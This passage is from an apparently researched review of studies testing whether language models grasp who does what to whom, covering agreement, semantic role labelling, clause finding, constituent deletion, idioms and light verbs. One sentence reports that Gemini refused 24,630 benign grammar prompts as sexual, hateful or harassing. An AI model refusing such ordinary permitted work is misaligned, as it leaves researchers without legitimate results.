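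These results aren't directly comparable because the models differed as well as the prompts. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Michaelov and Arnett cite the same study by Lampinen as showing that even Chinchilla often fails on harder grammatical tasks, presumably when it gets no examples.

Lappin agrees with Lampinen that models now outperform people on nested agreement. But Lappin doesn't conclude that models process sentences as people do, and attributes the models' advantage to memory, as Amouyal and colleagues did for the doubly nested clauses they tested.

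### What a correct verb leaves open

Suppose a model chose the right verb form in every sentence, however long. It would have shown that it can find the grammatical subject. The subject's semantic role is a further matter:

| Sentence | Noun that fixes the verb form | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyers near the judge save the author. | lawyers | lawyers |
| The authors near the judge are saved by the lawyer. | authors | lawyer |
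| The vases near the door break easily. | vases | none stated |

In the passive sentence, the correct form "are" agrees with "the authors", who are the ones being rescued. A model could therefore get every verb in the table right and still treat the authors as the rescuers. Many English verb forms also don't show agreement. "Saved" is the same after "the lawyer" and "the lawyers", so this test can't be applied to the earlier example, "The lawyer beside the judge saved the author". A model that keeps the judge from controlling the verb may still draw the wrong boundaries around the verb's arguments, an error that appears when models label roles in ordinary text.

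A test that connects agreement with roles has to change the subject while keeping the event the same. Kauf and colleagues did this by scoring both active and passive versions of sentences. Across sentences, the models' scores for the two versions correlated at 0.79 to 0.93, compared with 0.96 for people's ratings. They take this as a sign that the models generalise across voice.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two versions share nearly all their words. Scores for a sentence and its swapped version also correlated strongly, at up to 0.95 for BERT on sentences about two people. Those sentences share their words too, but they describe opposite events. Rare words lower the score of any sentence that contains them, regardless of who does what to whom.

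Accuracy on passive pairs is more telling, because a model that took the first noun as the agent would choose the wrong passive every time. The models preferred "The laptop was bought by the teacher" to "The teacher was bought by the laptop" about as reliably as they preferred the right active sentence, and the same was true when both nouns were people. On passives with two people, where animacy can't help, the models therefore used voice to match roles to positions, though with the same frequent errors as in the active.

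## Errors in labelling clauses and semantic roles in ordinary text

Tests of verb agreement mostly use short sentences that researchers wrote for the purpose. Newspaper sentences often have several verbs, with dates, places and asides scattered among the arguments. Researchers test whether models can handle such sentences with *semantic role labelling*, in which the model marks each verb's arguments and modifiers and names the role each one plays.

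### Marking up one sentence

Most of this work uses the labels of PropBank, a collection of hand-annotated sentences. Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026), in *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, describe the main ones. ARG0 is the agent, ARG1 the theme (for a verb like "save", the patient) and ARG2 a recipient or other secondary argument. ARGM marks a modifier, with a tag for time, place or manner. The labels depend on each participant's role in the event, not on word order, so in "The model was fine-tuned by engineers" the engineers are ARG0.

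In *Potential and Limitations of LLMs in Capturing Structured Semantics*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a longer version of the news sentence "The Bush administration earlier this year said it would extend steel quotas", with "said" as the verb to analyse.

| Words | Correct label | ChatGPT's label |
|---|---|---|
| The Bush administration | Agent (ARG0) | Agent, as one phrase with the next three words |
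| earlier this year | Time (ARGM-TMP) | Part of the agent |
| it would extend steel quotas | What the administration said (ARG1) | Assumed correct here |

ChatGPT found the right speaker but put the end of the phrase in the wrong place, so the agent swallowed the time phrase. The standard scoring rule, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, also follow, gives no credit for this. A marked argument counts only if the verb, both ends of the phrase and the role all match the annotators' version. The score combines two fractions:

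P (precision) = correct arguments ÷ arguments the model marked

R (recall) = correct arguments ÷ arguments the annotators marked

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

ChatGPT marked two arguments and got one right, so its precision is 1/2. The annotators marked three, so its recall is 1/3. F1 is therefore 0.4, which papers usually report as 40. One misplaced boundary lowers the score by 60 points because the agent is then wrong and the time phrase is missed.

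Such strict scoring is sometimes fair. In a sentence that begins "Associates of 81-year-old Justice Marshall say", the older GPT-3, given a simpler prompt, marked only "Justice Marshall" as the speaker, which is the wrong person and the answer the nearest-noun shortcut gives. But Li and colleagues also give the example "You are not thinking of going, right?", in which a model marked "going" where the annotators had "of going". No reader would misunderstand the sentence because of that. Both count equally as errors, so we can't tell from the score alone whether a model misread a sentence or only disagreed with the annotators about a preposition.

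### ChatGPT and five students

Cheng and colleagues wrote a program that had the model pick each verb's sense from a list, looked up the roles PropBank allows for that sense, and had the model mark the arguments, with three worked examples in the prompt. The program then matched each answer to the most similar words in the sentence, which corrected small copying errors such as a missing capital letter. The May 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 40.4 on *Wall Street Journal* articles, 39.4 on a second collection of other kinds of writing, and 38.6 on CoNLL-2012, a standard benchmark. Systems trained on large amounts of labelled text scored about 84 to 90 on the same tests.

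Much of that gap depends on the prompt and has little to do with the sentences. With no worked examples, ChatGPT scored 22.1 on the newspaper text, and with one it scored 39.1. Seven examples were no better than three. Cheng and colleagues also varied the wording. A bare request to label the verb's arguments scored 30.3, and adding the phrase "PropBank-style" raised the score to 46.0, the best result of all. Most of that 16-point gain must come from ChatGPT knowing the annotators' conventions, because the phrase adds no information about who did what in a sentence.

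Scores also depended heavily on the role. Agents and themes came out at almost 60, but phrases of direction at only 12.2. The examples of errors are a mixed bag:

| Sentence or part of one | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The Bush administration earlier this year said … | The agent absorbed a time phrase |
| One troubling aspect of DEC's results, analysts said, was its performance in Europe. | What the analysts said comes in two pieces, and each piece needs its own label |
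| The deregulation of railroads and trucking companies that began in 1980 … | "That" stands for "the deregulation" and needs a label saying so |
| The Treasury plans to raise $175 million … by selling … | The "by" phrase got a general adverbial label instead of manner |
| … lugged around her perennial work-in-progress | ChatGPT mislabelled "around" |

In the last three rows, a reader could understand the event fully and still make the mistake. The second row is harder to judge, since a model that took only half of the analysts' remark would have missed part of the meaning. The error in the first row fits a crude rule that everything before the verb is its subject. That rule works for "The lawyer saved the author" but fails when a modifier comes between the subject and the verb. One example can't show that ChatGPT generally followed such a rule. But the five students who did the same task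 labelled the time phrase separately, so the error wasn't just confusion about PropBank.

The students were university seniors without training in the task, and they received the same instructions and examples as ChatGPT. On 20 sentences, the students scored 70.1 and ChatGPT scored 48.5. Nearly 30% of the errors were common to both. The students and ChatGPT both had trouble with phrase boundaries and mislabelled "around". ChatGPT did worse than the students on modifiers and on arguments split into separate pieces.

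The students' score matters more here than ChatGPT's because it shows roughly how well people do when they understand the sentences but have no training in the labels. They scored 70, and ChatGPT was about 22 points below that, compared with about 50 below a perfect score. The comparison is rough because it uses only twenty sentences, and the students, who had qualifications such as China's CET-6 English test, had probably learned English as a second language. Native speakers might have scored higher.

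### Asking for clauses by name

A second study asked for grammatical units instead of roles. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Linguistic Blind Spots of Large Language Models*, took sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked models to find all the nouns in a sentence, or all the verb phrases, or all the clauses. (This is a different Cheng.) They suspected that easy sentences inflate scores on standard test sets, so they sorted sentences into eight levels of complexity and drew 125 from each. For comparison they also drew 1,000 at random. These are the F1 scores for GPT-3.5:

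| Unit | Random sample | Balanced for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 66.1 | 62.9 |
| Verbs | 55.9 | 47.7 |
| All word-level units | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Noun phrases | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| Verb phrases | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| All phrase-level units | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Clauses and larger units | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Scores depended much more on the kind of unit than on whether the sample was balanced. Llama 3 70B scored highest overall, with 29.2 on the random sample and 26.1 on the balanced one. It misidentified embedded clauses, failed to recognise verb phrases, and confused clauses with *complex nominals*. A complex nominal is a noun with its modifiers, or a clause that acts as a noun, so the last confusion is easy to make.

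Cheng and Amiri conclude that the models can handle simple units but fail on those built from simpler ones. If they are right, the models would also have trouble with argument structure, since a model that can't find a clause can't identify which verb a noun belongs to. But there are several reasons not to take the near-zero scores at face value.

The models are old: the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Llama and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024. Some did not always attempt the task. Gemini rejected 24,630 prompts as sexual, hateful or harassing, and its average score was about 1. The small Llama 2 and Mistral models sometimes copied the sentence back or replied that they didn't understand what to do.

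GPT-3.5 followed instructions better, so its zeros need another explanation. It called "officer" an adverb in "He remains chief executive officer", and in another sentence it tagged "has", "$" and "million" as pronouns. Yet it could define the terms correctly when asked, and it used "has" and "million" properly whenever it wrote English. Its zeros for clauses are also odd, because "He remains chief executive officer" is a single clause and a model that copied out the whole sentence should have been right. A score of zero over 1,000 sentences suggests a mismatch between what GPT-3.5 returned and what the scoring software expected. But worked examples should have corrected such a misunderstanding, and Cheng and Amiri found that they barely helped. The cause of the zeros is still unclear, so they are not enough to support a conclusion about grammar.

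### What labelled examples add

Later results show that much of the difficulty comes from the task rather than the sentences. The table gives CoNLL-2012 scores from studies that present the verb and format the answer differently, so only large gaps between scores are informative.

| System | Trained on labelled sentences? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with retrieved role descriptions (Li and colleagues) | No | 18.9 |
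| ChatGPT, three random examples (Cheng and colleagues) | No | 38.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, written instructions only (Youm and colleagues) | No | 42.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, plus a grammatical analysis of the sentence (Youm and colleagues) | No | 44.3 |
| ChatGPT, examples chosen for their similarity to the sentence (2023) | No | 82.8 |
| BERT-based labeller (Youm and colleagues) | Yes | 86.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, as in the first row (Li and colleagues) | Yes | 88.1 |

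The 82.8 comes from earlier work by Sun and others, which Li and colleagues cite for comparison. Sun's program searched the labelled data for sentences similar to the one being labelled and put them in the prompt. With random examples, ChatGPT scored less than half as much. A handful of examples can show a model how annotators treat a particular kind of phrase, but can't teach it English grammar. The gap between the two scores is therefore the clearest evidence that the scores near 40 understated what ChatGPT had worked out about the sentences.

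Li and colleagues' program looks up PropBank's descriptions of each verb and its roles, adds them to the prompt, and then has the model check and revise its own answer. One revision moved the boundary in the sentence about going, and another restored the word "bought", which the model had dropped while copying a sentence. The program beat older systems on several benchmarks in English and Chinese.

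Training on labelled sentences accounted for most of the improvement, and the aids contributed less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. Without further training, Llama 3 8B scored 18.9 even when given the descriptions. On a Chinese benchmark, Li and colleagues' full system, which used Qwen2.5-7B, scored 88.3. The trained model scored 80.4 without any of the aids, while the untrained model scored 3.4 with them. Self-correction added only about one point.

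Youm and colleagues ran the most recent test of a model not trained for the task. They gave gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, definitions of the roles and rules for the output, but no worked examples. It scored 42.2, although the precision and recall they report imply about 40.3. It did about as well as the ChatGPT model in the earlier study, which was two years older, and both did far worse than BERT after training. Over those two years, large models improved a great deal on comprehension questions about nested and garden-path sentences. The labelling score barely changed, so it probably measures something different from what those questions measure.

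Youm and colleagues then added a *dependency analysis* to the prompt, which links each word to the word it depends on. The score rose to 44.3. If gpt-oss-120b had failed mainly because it couldn't find the structure, giving it the structure should have helped far more. Min and colleagues' meaning graphs for GPT-4o raise the same doubt. The analysis did improve the boundaries of the phrases the model marked. In a sentence that begins "Fruit that shows a hint of black" and says that such fruit "fetches the best price", the model first marked only "Fruit" as the agent of "fetches". With the analysis, it marked the whole phrase, including the relative clause. Its first answer was too short, whereas ChatGPT's phrase for the Bush administration was too long, but both models had identified the right participant.

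Trained systems still make errors. Youm and colleagues compared their BERT-based labeller with AllenNLP, an older one, on the 4.8% of words where the two disagreed. Modifiers made up about 48% of the roles their own system missed, and ARG0, ARG1 and ARG2 together made up about 49%. The modifier it missed most often was the general adverbial, a catch-all label for phrases that are not clearly time, place or manner. ChatGPT had trouble with the same label in the Treasury sentence.

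This breakdown covers less than half of the errors. The two systems gave the same wrong label to 11% of all words, and the analysis of missing roles excludes these words. They probably include the hardest cases for trained labellers.

### Linking each word to another

Models can also learn to produce the dependency analysis themselves. In the sentence about steel quotas, "year" should link to "said". A model that linked it to "administration" would make the same mistake as ChatGPT, in a different notation. Researchers usually report the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words that the model links to the right word with the right relation, such as subject or object.

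Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, trained several models to write a sentence's grammatical analysis as a table with one row per word. GPT-4o mini scored 91.4 on English web text when it filled in the whole table at once, about the same as the older parser UDPipe (91.5). It scored 93.5 when it first wrote each word's part of speech, then the links between words, and then the names of those links. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 94.1. In each of 17 languages, their best model beat the older parsers on this score.

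These numbers are striking next to GPT-3.5's zero for clauses, but many links are easy, such as the one from "the" to the noun that follows it. Gemma 2 linked 95.5% of words to the right partner, so it still made about one error in every 22 words, or roughly one per newspaper sentence. A link also gives only a grammatical role, so even a perfect parser would not identify the agent and the patient.

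Like a probe, the trained parser shows that a model can produce the structure after training, but not that it relies on that structure when it processes text. For the open models, Matsuda and colleagues trained only 10 to 27 million parameters and left the original 2.6 to 9.3 billion unchanged, which is some evidence that most of the information was already there.

### Is naming a clause the same as understanding one?

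Many people who have used clauses fluently since early childhood couldn't pick out a dependent clause, because that skill is taught at school, if at all. The objection to all the tests above is that they measure this taught knowledge of grammar rather than the ability to use clauses.

Hu and Levy make the strongest version of this objection for language models in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They found that the further a question about language departs from next-word prediction, the less the answers agree with the model's probabilities. So a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that the model lacks the grammar. Cheng and Amiri cite this argument among the limitations of their own study.

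Correct answers are also an unreliable guide to what happens inside the model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song (2025) tested 21 open models both by asking them about language directly and by measuring the probabilities they assign, and found that both methods gave high accuracy. If a model could consult its own grammar, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than those of a second model with nearly identical knowledge. Song found no evidence that they did. A correct answer to "Which phrase is the agent?" may therefore draw on what the model has read about agents, and may not reflect how it processed the sentence.

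A fairer test would make structure matter without mentioning it. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) describe one in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*. They told people and ChatGPT that John has a special way of speaking: where others say "She had an idea", John says "she had". They then asked what John would say for "We put some orders together".

The single example fits many rules. Someone who thinks John drops the last two words will answer "We put some", while someone who thinks he drops the thing that was had, or put, will answer "We put together". The words "some orders" form a *constituent*, a group that works as a unit in the sentence, and "orders together" does not. The task can therefore distinguish a rule about positions from a rule about structure without using grammatical vocabulary.

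On English sentences that Liu and colleagues built to have the same structure as a matching set in Chinese, a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT from March 2023 removed a whole constituent 87% of the time, compared with 93% for people. On the Chinese sentences, ChatGPT did so 43% of the time, which was still above chance, and people did so 97% of the time. A simple network that was given the properties and positions of words, but was not trained on any language, needed about 50 examples to match ChatGPT's English results after one example.

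People and models remove different phrases from the same sentence depending on the examples they are shown, and researchers can infer a tree from enough of these removals. Suppose that in 1,000 trials on "John found the cat", a model removes "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. A tree that groups "found" with "the cat" accounts for 970 of the removals, while one that groups "John" with "found" accounts for 560. The best trees explained about 80% of the removals, for both people and ChatGPT, and resembled linguists' trees far more than expected by chance.

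The same model family had scored 11.8 when Cheng and Amiri asked it to list noun phrases. Removing one phrase is easier than finding all of them, so the tasks aren't equivalent. Even so, a model with no grasp of phrases would not match their boundaries so closely when deleting them.

The published version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), also compares ChatGPT's behaviour with its descriptions of sentence structure. The researchers asked ChatGPT to draw the tree of each sentence. These trees explained its removals less well than the trees the researchers had inferred from its behaviour. That gap is partly expected, because they had chosen the inferred trees for how well they explained the removals. The sentences that ChatGPT drew accurately were also not reliably the ones whose behavioural trees were accurate, with correlations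 below about 0.42, which is better evidence that the two abilities are separate.

### What removing phrases can't settle

Two findings limit what can be concluded from the experiment. ChatGPT was more sensitive than people to the wording of the story, and began adding "uh" and "um" when the prompt attributed the odd speech to a man who had had a stroke. It also tended to leave a grammatical sentence close in meaning to the original. A model that only preferred grammatical results would often remove whole phrases, because removing half a phrase leaves an ungrammatical sentence. However, ChatGPT still removed constituents from nonsense sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", so it wasn't relying on familiar content.

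The linguist Mark Liberman thinks the result is less surprising than it sounds. In *Latent trees* (Language Log, 2025), he points out that counts of neighbouring words already reveal a good deal of constituent structure. In a billion words of medical text, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which fits the meaning of "sickle cell anemia", anemia of the sickle-cell kind. "Rat bile" occurs 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, and "rat bile duct" means the bile duct of a rat. Liu and colleagues claim only that models use constituents, not that they acquire them by some special route, so this doesn't refute them. But it does mean that we shouldn't take sensitivity to phrases as a sign of deep understanding.

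The experiment also provides no evidence about roles. "The lawyer" is a constituent in both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", and a model that always removed it whole could still be wrong about who saved whom in both. The experiment does bear on the boundary errors, such as the one with the Bush administration. Liu and colleagues also tried ambiguous sentences in which only the meaning decides which words belong together. ChatGPT was slightly more likely to remove a group of words when the group made no sense. Whether the group made sense did not affect native speakers' choices, which suggests that the task doesn't prompt people to think about meaning.

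### The glarts

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, reach the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. Murphy's group includes Dentella and Günther, who ran the earlier test about Mary and Lucy. The group gave 26 prompts to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest reasoning setting, then ran them three more times.

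Some of these prompts do test argument structure. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is a grammatical sentence, meaning that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs. Murphy and colleagues replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", which could mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, and added one "glarts" too many, leaving a noun without a verb. The model labelled the string grammatical, and did so again with three extra nouns. It also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has three nouns that each need a verb but only two verbs. In its tree for that sentence, the model added a second "met".

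The objection about schoolroom terms doesn't excuse these answers, since "grammatical" is the only such term in the question. But the answers are still weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no answers from people, who are known to be bad at noticing a missing verb in nested sentences. They also allow that the errors in the trees may come from how the model draws them rather than from its grammar. The title makes a claim about what a model represents, and by Hu and Levy's argument no list of wrong answers can establish that. The larger o3 had also correctly answered 87% of Amouyal and colleagues' questions on structures that don't mislead the reader, including nested clauses.

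The most telling evidence about argument structure comes from a list on which the model correctly rejected all eleven ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones, including "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul". That sentence is grammatical because "win" takes a winner and a prize, and here the prize is Saul, who might be a pet or a robot. The model most likely rejected it because people aren't usually prizes, which is a fact about the world and not about the verb. Many readers would probably reject the sentence at first sight for the same reason.

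## Idioms and light verbs, where the object is not a participant

Most of the tests so far check whether a model gives each participant the right role. In some common English expressions, though, the noun after the verb names no participant. "The man kicked the bucket" has the same form as "The man kicked the ball", but it usually means that he died, and the event involves no bucket. "The man took a walk" has the same form as "The man took a book", but the walk is what he did. A reader who always treats the noun after the verb as the thing acted on will get most English sentences right, but will wrongly count the bucket and the walk as things acted on.

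In the idiom, the subject's role changes as well. Someone who kicks a ball is an agent, while someone who dies undergoes the event.

### Taking a walk and taking a book

Linguists call "took" in "took a walk" a *light verb*. It carries the tense and connects the subject to the noun, while the noun describes what happened. *A Lexicalized Tree Adjoining Grammar for English*, a formal grammar written for computers, lists 259 such verb-noun pairs with the verbs "do", "give", "have", "make" and "take".

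In *Choosing features for classifying multiword expressions*, Laporte (2018) treats "look" as the core of "Everyone took a look at our project", with two arguments, look(everyone, project). If "take" were the core, the look would be something that everyone acquired. "Everyone looked at our project" has the same two arguments, so a model that has worked out the structure should treat both sentences as reporting the same event.

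People disagree about whether "make" is a light verb in "make a joke", and rephrasing with a single verb doesn't always settle such cases. "He has the aim of getting rich" becomes "He aims to get rich", but English has no verb "to goal" for "He has the goal of getting rich". Laporte prefers a test with possessives. "He made Ann's car" is fine, but "He made Ann's joke" is odd, because the joke has to belong to the person who makes it.

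PropBank, the labelled collection behind most of the role-labelling scores, at first mislabelled light verbs. Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Dancing with Deer*, explain that its annotators gave "take" in "take a walk" the sense of acquiring something and bringing it along, so they had to mark "walk" as the thing taken, as they would "book" in "take a book". PropBank later added a tag for light verbs and drew the roles from the noun's event, so that a destination is a role of "walk" rather than "take".

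QA-SRL, which records roles as questions and answers about each verb, still has the problem. *Life is a Circus and We are the Clowns* (2022) notes that it reduces "take care" and "take off" to plain "take", with questions like "what takes something?" By the same method, "She took a long walk" would lead to the question "What did someone take?" and the answer "a long walk". A model that gives this answer is following the surface form, but it is scored as correct. Researchers still use these questions to measure what models know about roles, as in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026). Most verbs in ordinary text aren't light, so the flaw probably has little effect on average scores, but it makes such data useless for testing idioms and light verbs.

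### Idioms whose parts carry meaning

In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds to revealing and "beans" to the secret, whereas in "kick the bucket" neither word corresponds to any part of dying. Linguists call the first kind *decomposable*, and many have thought that this property determines how speakers can vary an idiom.

| Idiom | In the passive | With an inserted adjective |
|---|---|---|
| spill the beans | "The beans were spilled" can still mean that a secret came out | "He spilled some juicy beans": the secret was juicy |
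| kick the bucket | "The bucket was kicked" is about a real bucket | "He kicked the rusty bucket" is about a real bucket |

In "spill the beans", the object behaves like a patient because it stands for one, the secret being revealed. The object in "kick the bucket" doesn't refer to anything, so there is nothing for an adjective to describe or for a passive to promote to subject.

An inserted word can even be an argument. Bonial and colleagues analyse "Liu caught a stomach bug from Cooper", which has three roles: the person who falls ill, the illness and the source of infection. Liu would be the agent if the bug were an insect, but here Liu undergoes the event. "Stomach" identifies the illness, although it looks like a modifier of "bug". Similarly, if Liu catches the chess bug, "chess" names what Liu has become keen on. A model that relied only on grammatical position would label the bug as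 the patient and miss the role of "chess".

### Tracing an idiom through a network

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, used *causal tracing* to find where a model settles on a meaning. As in Ding's experiment on garden paths, they changed part of a network's internal activity and measured the effect on the output. They either disabled a part by replacing its activity with an average or copied activity from one sentence into another.

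The researchers chose 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible, and placed each in an unfinished sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" or "sick" fits the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated 20 likely next words for each reading of each idiom. The researchers then compared the total probability that the tested model gave to each set of words to see which reading it favoured. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and found similar patterns in three others of up to 8 billion parameters.

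To study how the model retrieves an idiom's meaning, Oh and colleagues first disabled one component at a time at the idiom's words. In the first four layers, this made the figurative endings less likely and the literal ones more likely. Attention in the second layer mattered most: without it, the total probability of the figurative endings fell by 0.30 and the total for the literal endings rose by 0.16. From the fifth layer on, disabling components changed almost nothing. Beyond the first layer, disabling components did much less harm to plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so", so these components do something specific to idioms.

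The rise in literal endings suggests that the early layers also suppress the literal reading. But literal endings could rise without suppression, because probabilities add up to 1 and whatever the figurative endings lose must go to other endings. Oh and colleagues therefore ran the reverse experiment. They copied the activity of the early components, and of 20 attention heads that had mattered for idioms, from the idiom sentence into "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative endings gained 0.17 on average and the literal ones lost 0.29, while copying randomly chosen components had almost no effect. The results varied greatly between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

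At "because", the first word after the idiom, the network's activity comes to resemble its activity for the figurative paraphrase more than for the literal one. Some information also travels directly from the idiom's words to the end of the sentence, bypassing "because". To isolate this direct route, Oh and colleagues replaced the activity at the idiom's words with activity from one of the paraphrases and restored the original activity at "because". The figurative paraphrase cut the probability of the literal endings by up to 0.25, while the literal paraphrase cut that of the figurative endings by at most 0.10. The direct route therefore carries mostly the literal reading and the route through "because" mostly the figurative one, so both remain available when the model predicts the next word.

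An earlier sentence, such as "The vending machine ate his coins", can make clear that an idiom is meant literally. Even after a context like this, disabling part of the second layer lowered the probability of the figurative endings by up to 0.33, so the model evidently retrieves the idiomatic meaning even when the context rules it out. Attention in roughly the fourth to eighth layers then uses the surrounding words to shift the prediction towards the literal reading.

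### One stored unit, or roles worked out each time?

If a network stored "kick the bucket" as a single unit, the phrase's meaning should appear early and depend on those exact words. Oh and colleagues' results fit this and suggest that the early layers compress the phrase into one figurative representation. But a network that stored the idiom only as a unit would have no literal reading to pass along the direct route. The network seems to look up the phrase and combine its words at the same time.

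In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) tested which words trigger the lookup by replacing one word at a time with a near-synonym in eight idioms, so that "a piece of cake" became "a slice of cake". The model was Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. By the fifth layer, its representation of "That was a piece of cake" had a similarity of about 0.6 to that of "That was easy", compared with less than 0.45 for the altered versions. The words of the idiom exchanged information mostly in the first three layers, and nearly all of this happened at the last word, because the idiom can't be identified before then.

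One attention head contributed to six of the eight idioms. To test whether it detects idioms in general, Gomes measured how strongly it matched nouns with verbs from the same idiom and from other idioms. "Music" matched "faced" with a score of 81, "hit" with 40 and "missed" with 0. "Boat" matched "missed" with 70 and "faced" with 8. The matches were specific to each idiom, so the model has learned particular pairs of words rather than a general signal that an object is not a participant.

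Neither study shows what role the model gives the subject. "Old" suits a man who dies and "angry" suits a man who kicks, so the endings hint at the role. However, a model could also choose "old" because "kick the bucket" is associated with death, without representing the man as someone who undergoes anything. The passive would be a stronger test, but both studies kept their idioms in their usual form. A model that only matches "kicked" with "bucket" should also interpret "The bucket was kicked by him" as being about death, while English speakers take it literally.

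High comprehension scores on idioms can also come partly from a tendency to treat phrases as idioms. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asked models what idioms mean without any context and found that each model leans towards figurative or literal answers. Models that leaned more towards the figurative generally scored higher at identifying figurative meanings. Similarly, a tendency to answer "yes" raised BERT's scores on true inferences.

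### Particular words or a structure?

Light verbs allow a cleaner comparison, because the same verb can take either kind of noun in otherwise identical sentences. In *Light or Full Verb?*, Franzon, Rosàs Gómez and Wanner (2026) built a set of such sentences in English, French and Spanish, using "make", "take", "give", "have", "receive" and their equivalents. For example, "During the day, they made a decision" is paired with "During the day, they made a cake". Each sentence also has a passive version, and the English set has 47,600 sentences in each voice.

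They measured surprisal in six small open models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters. In active sentences they measured it at the noun, to test whether "made" leads the model to expect "decision", and in passives at the verb, to test whether "a decision was" leads it to expect "made". Light-verb sentences had lower surprisal overall in every model, language and voice, but the pattern varied by verb. It was unclear for "receive" in active sentences, and in passives "make" was the most expected verb and "have" the least.

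Franzon and colleagues also examined how the models represented the nouns. In some layers, an automatic grouping perfectly separated the nouns in light-verb sentences from the others. But the nouns also differed in concreteness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the objects of full verbs, like "cake", averaged 4.82 and those of light verbs, like "decision", averaged 3.00. They conclude that the grouping reflects differences in meaning, of which concreteness is an important part, and not the construction alone.

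The surprisal results have a similar explanation. People write "make a decision" very often, so a model that only learned which words go together would expect "decision" after "made" without any idea that the decision isn't a thing somebody made. Laporte's possessive test could help here. A researcher could compute

[S(joke | He made Ann's) − S(joke | He made his)] − [S(car | He made Ann's) − S(car | He made his)]

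where S is surprisal as before. The first bracket measures how much less expected "joke" becomes when the owner is someone other than the subject, and the second does the same for "car". A model that has learned that the maker of a joke must also be its owner should give a clearly positive result. The frequency of "make a joke" wouldn't produce one by itself, because "made" and "joke" appear on both sides of the subtraction in the first bracket.

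Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *From Lemmas to Dependencies*, examined more directly whether classifiers rely on words or structure. They trained classifiers on 82,319 Turkish sentences, 9,491 of which contained a light verb, and restricted the information each one received. They then tested the classifiers on 147 new sentences in three equal groups: light verbs, literal uses of the same verbs, and unrelated sentences. In one typical pair, "Ali Ayşe'ye ilham verdi" (literally "Ali gave Ayşe inspiration") means that Ali inspired Ayşe, while "Ali Ayşe'ye kalem verdi" means that Ali gave her a pen.

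In a companion study, *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) gave the same test to three general-purpose models, first with instructions alone and then with labelled examples. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly, out of 49 per column.

| System | Unrelated sentences | Literal uses | Light verbs |
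|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, grammatical categories only | 100.0 | 91.8 | 10.2 |
| Simple classifier, dictionary forms of the words only | 98.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| BERTurk (a Turkish BERT), full sentences | 98.0 | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 98.0 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, several examples | 51.0 | 61.2 | 87.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructions only | 93.9 | 100.0 | 6.1 |
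| GPT-OSS-20B, several examples | 91.8 | 75.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructions only | 91.8 | 85.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, several examples | 87.8 | 98.0 | 71.4 |

The classifier given only grammatical categories labelled 5 of the 49 light-verb sentences as light, along with 4 of the 49 literal ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. It could hardly have done better, since "gave inspiration" and "gave a pen" have the same surface grammar. It also only counted the categories in a sentence, without recording which noun went with which verb, so its failure isn't evidence that richer structural information would fail too.

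The classifier that saw only dictionary forms found about half of the light verbs but mislabelled a quarter of the literal uses. A stricter threshold raised its accuracy on literal uses to 95.9% but cut it to 18.4% on light verbs. BERTurk did best among the trained systems, but it depended heavily on exact word forms. When Karakaş and Şimşek trained it on dictionary forms and tested it on sentences that a program had reduced to dictionary forms, it found only 14.3% or 36.7% of the light verbs, depending on the version. They suspect that small differences between the program's dictionary forms and those in the training data explain the low scores.

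With instructions alone, the three general-purpose models labelled almost everything as literal. This probably says more about the question than about Turkish, since the models had to guess what the researchers counted as a light verb, and a few examples changed the results dramatically. The examples helped Llama least. It found 87.8% of the light verbs but also labelled about half of the unrelated sentences as light, so it had mostly switched its bias. Qwen's 71.4% came with 98.0% on the literal uses of the same verbs, which is much better evidence that a model can separate the two. (The best BERTurk still had a slightly higher overall score, 86.4% against 85.7%.)

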